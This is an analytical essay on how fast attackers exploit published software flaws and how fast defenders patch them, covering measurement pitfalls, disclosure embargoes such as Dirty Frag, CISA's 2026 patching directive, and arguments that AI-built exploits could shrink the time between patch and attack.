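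VulnCheck also warns that an attack on the day of publication does not always involve a zero-day, because a maker may release a patch or an advisory well before anyone publishes the CVE record. VulnCheck itself published the records for 81 of the 884 flaws. Microsoft and Apple often reveal a flaw and the attacks on it in the same notice, which puts the flaw in the top row however long the attacks have been going on.

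Some measurements use the date on which a flaw enters the US National Vulnerability Database, which is usually later still. Recorded Future's *The Race Between Security Professionals and Adversaries* found in 2017 that 75 per cent of flaws were public before they reached the database, by a median of seven days. More recently, Tenable's *Cyber Risk Lurks in the Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* put the average delay at 15 days. Measuring from the database date will therefore make many n-days look like zero-days.

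### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, created by Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, produced some of the most widely quoted figures of 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* describes it as based on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, with a median time to exploitation of 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*, which also refers to a critique, reports that the clock later showed an average of under 20 hours. An early version of the clock fitted an exponential curve to the results and extended it into the future. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reported that the time was heading for one minute.

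The website groups flaws by the year of their publication, which gives older flaws more time to collect late attacks. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose attackers never change their behaviour. Of every five flaws they ever use, they attack one on the day of publication and the others after 6 months, 18 months, 3 years and 6 years. Someone who looks at the data in October 2026 sees this:

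| Publication date | Attacks so far | Median time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 5 of 5 | 18 months |
| January 2022 | 4 of 5 | 12 months |
| January 2024 | 3 of 5 | 6 months |
| January 2026 | 2 of 5 | 3 months |
| September 2026 | 1 of 5 | 0 |

The median falls from a year and a half to nothing, although no attacker has become any faster.

The old figures are also likely to be too high. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) points out that almost nobody tracked exploited flaws in 2018. If the only recorded date for a flaw is its later listing in CISA's catalogue, the calculated time to exploitation can be years too long, as it would be for the WannaCry flaw. (The blog dates the catalogue's start to October 2022, almost a year too late, but this does not affect the argument.) The method therefore overstates the times for old flaws and understates those for new ones, and both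 errors make the decline look steeper.

The blog also criticises the website for not defining which exploits it counts. They could be any code that works, only code that works reliably on many systems, or only exploits that attackers have already used. The website leaves proofs of concept out of the calculation, but the blog notes that researchers often confuse these with working exploits. A later version of Zero Day Clock also reports a trimmed mean, which ignores the highest and lowest 5 per cent of values but does not account for attacks that have yet to happen.

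A fair comparison tracks every flaw for the same length of time after publication. Garrity grouped flaws into half-year cohorts and counted those with evidence of an attack within 31 days of publication. The count was roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for the 2024 cohort and 194 for the 2025 cohort. Evidence that surfaces later may raise the 2026 count. Still, this is the best available test of whether attackers are using more new flaws soon after publication, and it shows almost no change since 2024.

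Some attackers may still have become faster. The table above shows no sign of this, since attacks shifted from the day of publication to the following month. But VulnCheck's categories are too broad to rule it out, because a flaw attacked 20 days after publication in 2024 counts the same as one attacked after two days in 2026.

### How few flaws attackers are known to use

All these measurements leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody has been seen to attack. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of attacks on 5.5 per cent of about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. The common claim that attackers use about 6 per cent of flaws comes from this finding.

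More recent figures are mostly much lower. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's combined catalogues covered under 1 per cent of CVE records. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 flaws under attack in the first half of 2026 and 21,667 newly disclosed ones, a ratio of 1.1 per cent. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws peaked at 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and had fallen to 1.4 per cent by the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent from the previous half-year, while the number published rose by 45 per cent.

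The estimates differ partly because they count different evidence. Jacobs and colleagues used alerts from security products, which can include failed attempts, whereas most catalogues depend on someone reporting an attack. Flashpoint and VulnCheck compare attacks on flaws of any age with the number of new flaws, so many new CVE records lower their ratios at once, even if attackers use those flaws later. Their ratios therefore do not measure the share of flaws that attackers will ever use.

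Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or proof of concept, 72 per cent had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security. Estimates of how many flaws have such code vary. Tenable found a public proof of concept for 2.6 per cent of 63,862 flaws, whereas Flashpoint reports public or functional exploit code for 19 per cent in early 2026. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026) attributes much of the growth in public exploit code in 2025 to proofs of concept written by AI, some of which do not work.

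Unnoticed attacks may explain part of the low share, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12. But even if people noticed attacks on only one in five of the flaws that attackers use, VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent would rise only to 7 per cent, and more than nine-tenths of flaws would still be unused.

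Another explanation is that attackers already have other ways to break in. In the incidents that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, they used the credentials of accounts that lacked a second login check in 43.9 per cent of cases and exploited a flaw in 24.6 per cent. Someone who can buy a working password has little reason to spend weeks developing an exploit.

Many flaws are also not worth the effort to attack. Help Net Security describes two flaws from 2023 that attackers took up at different speeds. One let strangers past the login check of a payment plugin for WordPress, and attackers used it on a large scale soon after an exploit appeared. The other was a memory-safety flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software. It received immediate attention and had public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several memory protections. Mandiant's analysts thought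 that such differences in difficulty and value predict the timing of attacks better than media coverage or the release of an exploit.

These explanations have different consequences if exploits become easier to write. Attackers held back by the difficulty would use more flaws, but those who already have stolen passwords might not. So far, flaws found with the help of AI have been attacked about as often as flaws in general. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's catalogue and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3 per cent. Most of the 1,061 have not been public for long.

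### What AI had to do with it

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell by 70 days, from 63 to −7. It had already fallen by 58 days for flaws disclosed in 2023, when AI models could not yet find and exploit flaws in real software on their own. AI agents therefore did not cause that 58-day fall, which came from some mixture of zero-days, better detection and changing samples.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI" and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Rapid7 (2026) similarly describes AI as speeding up familiar methods, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails and correcting faulty malware. These judgements concern breaches in general and do not establish how often attackers used AI to write exploits sooner. An investigator who finds an exploit on a victim's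 machine usually cannot tell how long it took to write, who wrote it, or whether AI wrote it.

The data for early 2026 add little. Garrity thinks the danger from AI is overhyped relative to the evidence, but expects it will take time to see what happens as the most capable models become more widely available. His figures end in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

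## How long defenders take to repair

A programmer can make a one-line repair like the one in cJSON within minutes, but someone must first report the flaw and someone else must confirm it. The owners of affected machines must then install the new version, which routinely takes weeks in large organisations.

### From report to release

The programming language OCaml has a fairly typical procedure for handling reported flaws. People report serious flaws privately, and the OCaml security team promises a first reply within three working days. One member then checks whether the flaw is real, contacts the maintainers of the affected package, requests a CVE number and works out which versions contain the flaw. The finder, the team and the maintainers agree on how long to keep the flaw secret, usually 90 days.

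Checking and ranking reports, which security teams call triage, takes skilled people. A false report can take as long to check as a true one, and AI has made both kinds easy to produce. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs forced two reporting programmes to close. One belonged to cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software.

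The maintainers then have to find every place the same mistake occurs and correct it in each version people still use, without breaking features customers depend on. If they hurry, they may leave part of the flaw in place. The first patch for the Log4j flaw in December 2021 was incomplete. The project released three more before the end of the month, so owners who had patched immediately had to patch again.

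Releasing the patch takes coordination when several makers ship the same code. Linux distributors such as Ubuntu and Red Hat each build their own version of the kernel. If one of them releases a fix early, attackers can study it and target the other distributors' customers.

Some projects announce the time of a release in advance so that owners can have staff ready. Drupal, a program for running websites, did this in May 2026. Itai Goldman of the security company Miggo explains in SC Media that the announcement also gave attackers time to prepare. His team did its research beforehand and, using Anthropic's Claude Code, had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch came out. The model got stuck once and a person had to help it.

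### Why owners wait

Goldman also lists the steps an organisation may have to take before it changes a system that people rely on: checking what other software depends on the system, trying the patch on a test copy, making backups, preparing a way to undo the change and getting approval. The organisation then waits until it can safely shut the system down. A factory that runs around the clock may be able to do this only a few times a year, and a hospital cannot restart a monitor while a patient is attached to it.

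The caution is reasonable, because patches sometimes break things. In January 2018, Microsoft stopped sending a security update to some computers with AMD processors because it left them unable to start. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 made hospitals in several countries postpone operations.

Suppose one patch in 50 causes an outage that costs £200,000, and a week of testing would catch the problem. Installing every patch immediately then costs an average of £4,000 per patch. If a break-in would cost £2 million, waiting a week is cheaper as long as the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below 0.2 per cent. The chance is probably lower than that for most flaws, since catalogues record attacks on only about one flaw in a hundred, and attackers don't reach every organisation that has it. But waiting is likely to cost more than it saves when attackers start using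 a flaw on the first day.

Owners can't patch some devices at all, such as the hospital scanners with Windows XP built in and many old phones and home routers whose makers have stopped writing updates. These devices may work well for another ten years. Owners can replace or disconnect them, but both cost money.

### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes the details only when a patch is out or a deadline has passed. The deadline exists because a maker has little reason to hurry while its customers don't know about the flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, makers usually get up to 90 days, a norm that Google's Project Zero team popularised. Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products.

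The 90-day deadline is a convention with many exceptions. If the maker releases a patch in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days, and the mailing list on which Linux distributors share undisclosed flaws limits embargoes to 14 days.

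Himanshu Anand, a security researcher at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that AI has made the 90-day norm obsolete. As The Decoder summarises his argument, the norm depends on four assumptions:

- The finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.
- Anyone else who finds it will also take their time.
- The maker has a comfortable head start in writing the patch.
- After the patch is out, attackers need days or weeks to build an exploit from it.

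In April 2026, Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get anything for free. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. Nobody knows how many others had found it but not reported it. Earlier studies estimated a 5.7 to 20 per cent chance per year that anyone else would find a given flaw.

Anand chose this case because it was striking, so it doesn't give a new rate. The flaw was also a logic error on a website that anyone could test, which is much easier to find than a memory-safety flaw deep in an operating system. The company had known about the flaw since the first report, and if it had repaired it in the first week, most of the later finders would not have found it.

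As evidence against the fourth assumption, Anand describes using a language model to help turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building web pages, into an exploit in 30 minutes. Most server owners can't install an update that quickly. The exploit could only take a server out of service, which is much less serious than running code on it.

### Dirty Frag

Anand's evidence against the third assumption is the failure, in May 2026, of an embargo on Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim found the flaws in late April, and they affected all major Linux distributions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

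Kim reported his discovery privately on 30 April. He and the distributors agreed to keep it secret until 12 May so they could release patches together. On 7 May someone else published an exploit. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that Kim consulted the Linux maintainers and, at their request, published his own description and a working exploit the same day. No distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft saw attackers using the flaw within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

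The secret got out because a hacker who uses the name SiCk built an exploit from the fix, as he explained on a security mailing list. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) says that a maintainer had already added a fix for one of the two flaws to a public copy of the kernel's source code. Another researcher then remarked in public that the change resembled the repair of Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw disclosed the week before. SiCk read the change, saw what it repaired and published his exploit on 7 May. He had no contact with anyone who knew about the embargo, and he apologised to Kim. Early accounts in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* and The Decoder gave the wrong impression that a third party had discovered the flaw independently.

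The exploits could have appeared without a leak, because the developers had already published code that revealed the flaw the distributors were keeping secret. SiCk claims only that at least one of the exploits in circulation was his, so someone else may have found the flaw separately.

Dirty Frag is therefore weaker evidence about AI than Anand suggests. SiCk doesn't mention using a language model, and people could read Linux fixes long before such models existed. In January 2018, the embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre ended six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and guessed the reason. AI could make broken embargoes much more common, because a model can read every change to a public project, which no person can do.

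### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, and his colleagues shared a fix for a flaw so that it could be discussed. Within about ten minutes, a website received probes for the flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public projects for fixes, according to Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*.

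The timing could be a coincidence. The probes tried to reach files outside a website's public folders, and automated scanners send such requests all the time. The evidence would be more convincing if somebody had compared the number of probes before and after the fix appeared.

Independently of the probes, Madhavapeddy found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). An attacker who heard the same rumour could have started before there was a public patch to study. This is one maintainer's account of one flaw, and he could recognise a correct result at once because he already knew the answer. An attacker would have to sort it from the false alarms. But a hint removes much of the searching that took Anthropic about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

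The finding raises a concern about a policy that Project Zero began trialling in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, so that companies that build on the product know a fix is coming. It leaves out technical details that would help attackers. A product's name is a much vaguer hint than the one Madhavapeddy gave his agents, since a product may have millions of lines of code, but it could be enough to help an agent find the flaw in a small program.

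### The case for keeping embargoes

Anand wants software makers to treat every critical flaw as an emergency, and the people who find flaws to insist on shorter deadlines. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy has proposed that open-source projects write fixes in private and release them continuously. The binding rules that changed in 2026 apply mainly to flaws that attackers are already using. European makers now have 24 hours to warn the authorities, and US agencies are getting new patching deadlines.

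None of this is a good reason to abandon embargoes. When the Dirty Frag embargo failed, every user of an affected system faced a public exploit with no patch to install. Announcing flaws immediately would always put users in that position.

Anand's figures illustrate how the risk of an embargo grows with its length. Ten other finders in six weeks is about one every four days. At that rate, 21 more people would find the flaw during a 90-day embargo, and about one during a five-day embargo. Suppose one finder in 20 is an attacker, and they all search independently. The chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw is then 66 per cent in 90 days, 15 per cent in 14 days and 6 per cent in five. Publishing immediately raises it to 100 per cent. By this measure, a short embargo is better than none, even in a case as extreme as Anand's.

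A short embargo works only if the maker can write a sound patch in time. A company that can repair its own website in an hour needs very little secrecy. A flaw in a processor or a phone component may need changes from a dozen companies, and a five-day deadline would mostly produce bad patches or none. For projects that develop in public, it also matters whether distributors are ready when the fix is published. If the Linux developers had kept the fix private until the distributors were ready, or the distributors had been ready sooner, SiCk could not have read it before users could protect themselves.

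### How long installation takes

As with exploitation, the results depend on when the clock starts and on what people count.

In the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days after detection, up from 32 the year before (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The 13,000 organisations in the data had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 38 per cent. The security software company Qualys supplied some of the data, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives further results from more than a billion Qualys records. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the credit-rating agency's analysis of flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026, which used data from Bitsight, a company that rates other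 companies' security.

| Data | Start of the clock | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Detection in the organisation | Median time to full repair | 43 days |
| Qualys | Detection | Median time to repair | 9 days |
| Qualys | Listing in the KEV catalogue | Share still open after 28 days | 35% |
| Moody's, exploited flaws | Disclosure | Median time to repair | 87 days |
| Moody's, other flaws | Disclosure | Median time to repair | 107 days |

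Verizon and Qualys both measure repair time from detection, yet Verizon's median is almost five times Qualys's. This is probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as repaired only when an organisation has dealt with all of them. The last machine takes much longer than a typical one. If each unpatched machine had an even chance of being patched in any nine-day period, independently of the rest, an organisation with 19 machines would need 43 days to have an even chance of patching them all.

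The figure of 26 per cent makes repair look worse than it is, for the same reason. Qualys found that about 9 per cent of cases stay open in the long run. If an organisation had 14 affected machines, each with a 9 per cent chance of being left out, it would repair all of them only 27 per cent of the time, even though it would patch about 91 per cent of them on average. This calculation assumes that the machines are independent, but in practice they are less so because the same people look after them. The median of 43 days, however, presumably leaves out the flaws that organisations never finished repairing, which would make it too low.

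Moody's medians are longer partly because it measures from disclosure, and an organisation may not notice for weeks that it has the flaw. The samples also differ, because Qualys has data only on organisations that use its scanner, and these probably take patching more seriously than most. Moody's warns that repair times may have changed since February.

In all three sources, patching exploited flaws takes weeks or months, and the Verizon and Qualys data show it getting slower. The share of cases still open four weeks after a KEV listing was 27 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Verizon blames the number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier, according to CISO Platform. AI is unlikely to have caused this slowdown, since the incidents in Verizon's report end in October 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI. That surge will give defenders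 more to patch. Poireault notes that Microsoft broke its record for patches in a monthly release three times in a row in 2026.

Abbasi reports that the number of cases linked to the KEV catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and concludes that there is now more work than people can do by hand. Qualys may have recorded more cases partly because it gained customers or scanned more of their machines, and Abbasi doesn't separate these causes. Qualys sells automatic patching, so it benefits from the conclusion.

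Verizon suggests that the Qualys data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that needs human approval can go. An average over all exploited flaws can't establish such a limit, because owners treat some flaws as more urgent than others. Owners responded much faster in July 2026, when Searchlight Cyber disclosed wp2shell, a pair of WordPress flaws it had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaws let a stranger run code on any standard WordPress site running a version released since December 2025.

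Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that, at the time of disclosure, 60 per cent of organisations using WordPress in the cloud had at least one vulnerable installation, and 25 per cent had one exposed to the internet. Within 24 hours, these shares had fallen to 50 and 10 per cent. If they had kept falling at the same rates, the share with an exposed installation would have halved every 18 hours, and the share with any vulnerable installation would have halved in almost four days.

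WordPress can install security updates automatically, which most hospital and factory software can't. Some of the organisations may also have temporarily taken their sites offline instead of patching them. Still, a large group of owners can react within a day if the danger is obvious and the patch is easy to install. Some didn't react fast enough, and Wiz saw several attackers break into WordPress sites soon after the disclosure.

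### Official deadlines

CISA can order US civilian agencies to patch flaws by a certain date. A 2019 directive gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws on machines exposed to the internet and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Another directive, in November 2021, generally allowed two weeks for newer flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months for older ones. It carried no penalty for agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

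On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces both, and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of answers. "Check" in the table means the agency must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in.

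| Machine exposed to the public | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
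| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and check |

The directive requires agencies to fix a few flaws quickly and lets them postpone most of the rest. At one large agency, only 1 per cent of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). An agency can also gain time by taking a machine off the internet, which moves it to a different row.

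The deadlines depend on CISA labelling flaws correctly. CISA marks the WannaCry flaw as not automatable, so an agency would have 14 days to fix it on an office computer that can't be reached from outside. If CISA marked the flaw as automatable, the agency would have three days and would also have to check for a break-in. Many flaws have no label. When the directive came out, CISA had rated only 45.8 per cent of CVEs on automation and impact, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells such ratings.

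Checking for a break-in takes time that defenders also need for patching. Restarting a computer to finish a patch erases its memory, including any traces of an attacker there. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance therefore tells agencies to save this evidence before they patch, and to do both within 24 hours of a KEV listing. A full report on the machine should follow within 72 hours.

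Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. The related rules of FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, become mandatory on the same date. The directive does not bind private companies, but CISA encourages them to follow it.

### What a faster exploit changes

A simple formula shows how patching speed and exploit speed interact. Suppose that a machine that still lacks the patch has the same chance of getting it every day, however long it has been waiting. The number of vulnerable machines then halves at regular intervals. If h is the patching half-life and t is the time since the patch came out, the share of machines still vulnerable is

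2^(−t/h)

If an exploit appears after five days, 89 per cent of the machines (2^(−5/30)) are still vulnerable when the half-life is 30 days, compared with 3 per cent (2^(−5)) when the half-life is one day.

| Patching half-life | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 5 days | Exploit after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | less than 0.1% | 3% | 89% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 31% | 96% |
| 10 days | 13% | 71% | 98.9% |
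| 30 days | 50% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 90 days | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |

If attackers need four hours instead of five days to produce an exploit, owners with a half-life of 30 days are barely affected, because most of their machines would still have been vulnerable after five days. Owners with a half-life of one day lose almost all the protection that fast repair gave them. The number of vulnerable machines they have when the exploit appears rises from about a twenty-eighth of the slow group's number to nine-tenths of it.

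This is the share that is vulnerable when the exploit appears, but attackers can't usually reach every machine immediately. Suppose they need ten days to reach half of the machines, patched or not. If the exploit appears after four hours, they would reach about 8 per cent of the quick owners' machines before the patch is installed, compared with 75 per cent of the slow owners'. If it appears after five days, the shares would be 0.3 and 67 per cent. Quick patching still helps a great deal against attackers who work through their targets gradually, but it helps little against a worm that reaches everything within hours.

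Real patching departs from the formula. Organisations that test patches first may install nothing for days, so their share of vulnerable machines stays at 100 per cent and then drops quickly. Monthly maintenance has a similar effect, because the share drops sharply on one night and then stays almost unchanged until the next month's maintenance.

Most groups of machines also include some that defenders repair quickly and some that they repair slowly. If half of the machines have a half-life of one day and the other half have one of 30 days, 46 per cent are still vulnerable after five days. A single half-life of about four and a half days would give the same result, but would leave only 1 per cent vulnerable after a month instead of the true 25 per cent. A half-life measured in the first week can therefore greatly underestimate how many machines remain vulnerable in the following months.

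Some machines never get the patch. In the Qualys data, 88 per cent of cases were still open on the day CISA listed the flaw, and 35 per cent were open four weeks later. The share then levelled off at 9 per cent, or roughly 47 million cases. If it had kept falling at its early rate, halving every 21 days, only about 0.2 per cent would have been open after six months. An attacker who will accept any victim can find many among the cases left open, even without acting quickly.

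## The argument that AI could cut exploitation to hours

An owner who patches within a day is fairly safe as long as attackers need several days to build an exploit. Many people now argue that AI will eliminate that delay, or already has. The worry predates language models. In 2008, when Brumley and colleagues automatically generated exploits from patches, the SANS Internet Storm Center concluded that users no longer had time to patch safely.

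### Where the argument comes from

In 2017, a year after Mayhem won DARPA's contest, Jason Healey of Columbia University wrote that by 2025 or 2030 an attack run by a supercomputer might overwhelm every traditional defence, and that only another supercomputer could respond in time. Healey (2026) quotes this forecast in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* and now expects defenders to struggle with tens of thousands of flaws found by AI.

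*What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, is an early version of this argument in writing on AI risk. Steinhardt extrapolated from the models of the time and expected a hypothetical 2030 model to be better than people at hacking. He thought it would work about five times as fast as a person, or 125 times as fast if its operator accepted less total output. At 125 times, the 22 days in RAND's data would shrink to about four hours, even if RAND's developers had worked day and night. Steinhardt also pointed out that checking whether an exploit works is easy, so a model could practise on open-source code before it attacked anyone. He didn't discuss patches or how long owners take to install them.

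*Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes*, a post by valmarelox, describes a system that built exploits for published flaws in open-source packages in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. valmarelox predicts that defenders will have to respond in minutes instead of weeks. However, the exploits worked only against small test applications that the system had written around the faulty packages.

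AI developers then made similar claims about their own models. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned some Firefox and Windows patches into working exploits within hours, and suggests that "N-hour" is now a more accurate term than "N-day". In September 2026, Schneier agreed with Microsoft that the time available for patching had shrunk to "immediately".

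Some of these accounts make past attackers look slower than they were. Xiao and colleagues write that 16 of the 25 n-days in Mandiant's 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit. They seem to have reversed the figure, because Mandiant's percentages imply that attackers exploited 16 of the 25 within a month. Blake, in *The vulnerability crisis*, claims without giving data that attackers now exploit flaws within a day of Microsoft patching them, whereas five months earlier they took four days.

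### The premises

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Commodity software always contains exploitable flaws, so there will always be new patches.
2. Patches and advisories reveal the flaws they fix.
3. Building an exploit from that information is mostly skilled programming and reasoning.
4. AI can do this work faster and more cheaply than people, and in many copies at once.
5. Owners will still take days or weeks to install patches.

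Therefore, most unpatched machines will become attackable within hours of disclosure.

There is good evidence that flaws are plentiful, that patches reveal them and that owners are slow to install them. The claims about AI building exploits are newer and less certain. Building an exploit may also take more than programming and reasoning. For example, someone attacking a factory controller needs a physical controller to test on, which an AI model can't supply.

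The conclusion may seem to require an exploit for almost every flaw, but an unpatched machine usually lacks several patches, and one working exploit is enough. Mythos Preview fully exploited 8 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test, or 38 per cent. If it did equally well on other flaws, and its successes were independent, a machine missing five patches would have a 91 per cent chance of being open to at least one exploit. (The Windows exploits only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in.)

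### Adding up the steps

An attackable machine is not necessarily under attack. If the steps follow one another, the time from disclosure to the first attack is

total time = learning of the flaw + building the exploit + testing it + finding targets + launching the attack

The times in this table are assumptions, except that the 22 days come from RAND:

| Step | People do everything | AI builds the exploit | AI speeds up other steps too |
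|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the flaw | 12 hours | 12 hours | 15 minutes |
| Building the exploit | 22 days | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Testing it | 1 day | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Finding targets | 1 day | 1 day | 45 minutes |
| Launching the attack | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 25 days | 3 days 4 hours | 8 hours |

When AI is used only to build the exploit, that step becomes 132 times as fast, but the whole attack becomes only about eight times as fast because the other steps still take three days. An attack within hours is possible only if every step is quick.

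Some of the other steps can be very quick without AI. A simple program can watch for new patches day and night. Attackers can list in advance the machines that run popular products, so finding targets adds no time. Launching a worm takes almost no time either. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm scanned more than 90 per cent of the internet in under ten minutes, according to Healey, who was working at an investment bank at the time. The bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched. But Microsoft had released the patch six months before the worm appeared, so almost all the delay came before the launch.

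Testing may be harder to shorten, because a crashed computer takes the same time to restart whether a model or a person is running the test. Xiao and colleagues add that evading detection takes time and resources. An attacker who does all of this in eight hours has reached only the first victim.

### Many flaws at once

Running more copies of a model lets it work on more flaws at once, but doesn't make it faster on a single flaw. If one copy needs four hours to build an exploit, a hundred copies can build a hundred exploits in four hours, but the first one still takes four hours. Steinhardt describes how an operator could instead use the hardware for 125 copies to run a single copy 25 times as fast.

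The number of exploits AI could produce may matter more than how fast it produces each one. Ten experts who each take 22 days per exploit would produce about 166 a year. Software makers and researchers published around 4,000 flaws rated Critical in 2025, according to *Vulnerabilities and exploits* by Timothée Chauvin. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, including failed attempts. At that price, 4,000 exploits would cost $8 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. This estimate is very rough, because the model failed on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws and might still have failed on them with more money.

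If AI made exploits cheap and numerous, that would undermine the usual way of deciding what to patch first. CISA's new rules let agencies postpone most repairs, which makes sense only while attackers ignore most flaws.

AI could also increase the number of attackers. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) recalls the "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who used tools written by others. They could attack a flaw only after someone else had made a tool for it, but a capable model could make one on request.

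### Attackers who don't wait for a patch

One objection is that, on average, attackers already exploit flaws before defenders have a patch to install, so AI can't shorten the time defenders have to install it. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites Mandiant's average time to exploit of −7 days, which means that exploitation began an average of a week before the patch was released. Turning patches into exploits faster doesn't help someone who attacks before the patch exists.

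But faster exploit-building would mainly help the attackers who come after the patch, including the criminals who attack whichever machines they can find.

The consultancy ControlPlane and Elze (*Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, 2026) both note that time to exploit was falling before many people used language models. But they expect AI to shorten it further.

### Do attackers lack time or a reason?

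Attackers are known to exploit only 1–2% of published flaws. Chauvin thinks this is mostly because they lack the time to exploit more. He compares the 4,000 Critical flaws of 2025 with the roughly 240 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws that year, a ratio of 17 to one, and expects AI to close the gap. The comparison is loose because some of the 240 were older or rated below Critical. Chauvin also assumes that every Critical flaw is worth exploiting.

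The security researcher Joshua Saxe disagrees. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, he argues that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, which is usually a fraudulent email, a stolen password or an old flaw. He points out that AI has made convincing text, voices and fake videos almost free, but that the flood of fraud and misinformation has been much smaller than predicted.

A reader replied that losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. But losses had already reached $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Losses therefore grew by a larger percentage each year, on average, before cheap language models than after, which supports Saxe.

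Attackers' lack of time and lack of a reason partly overlap, because both depend on cost. Suppose a break-in at a small clinic would earn an attacker $3,000, but an exploit for its obscure booking software takes $10,000 of an expert's time. The attacker will leave the clinic alone, but if a model can do the work for $500, the clinic becomes worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that many organisations patch slowly because they assume attackers won't bother with them, and that AI could make this assumption wrong.

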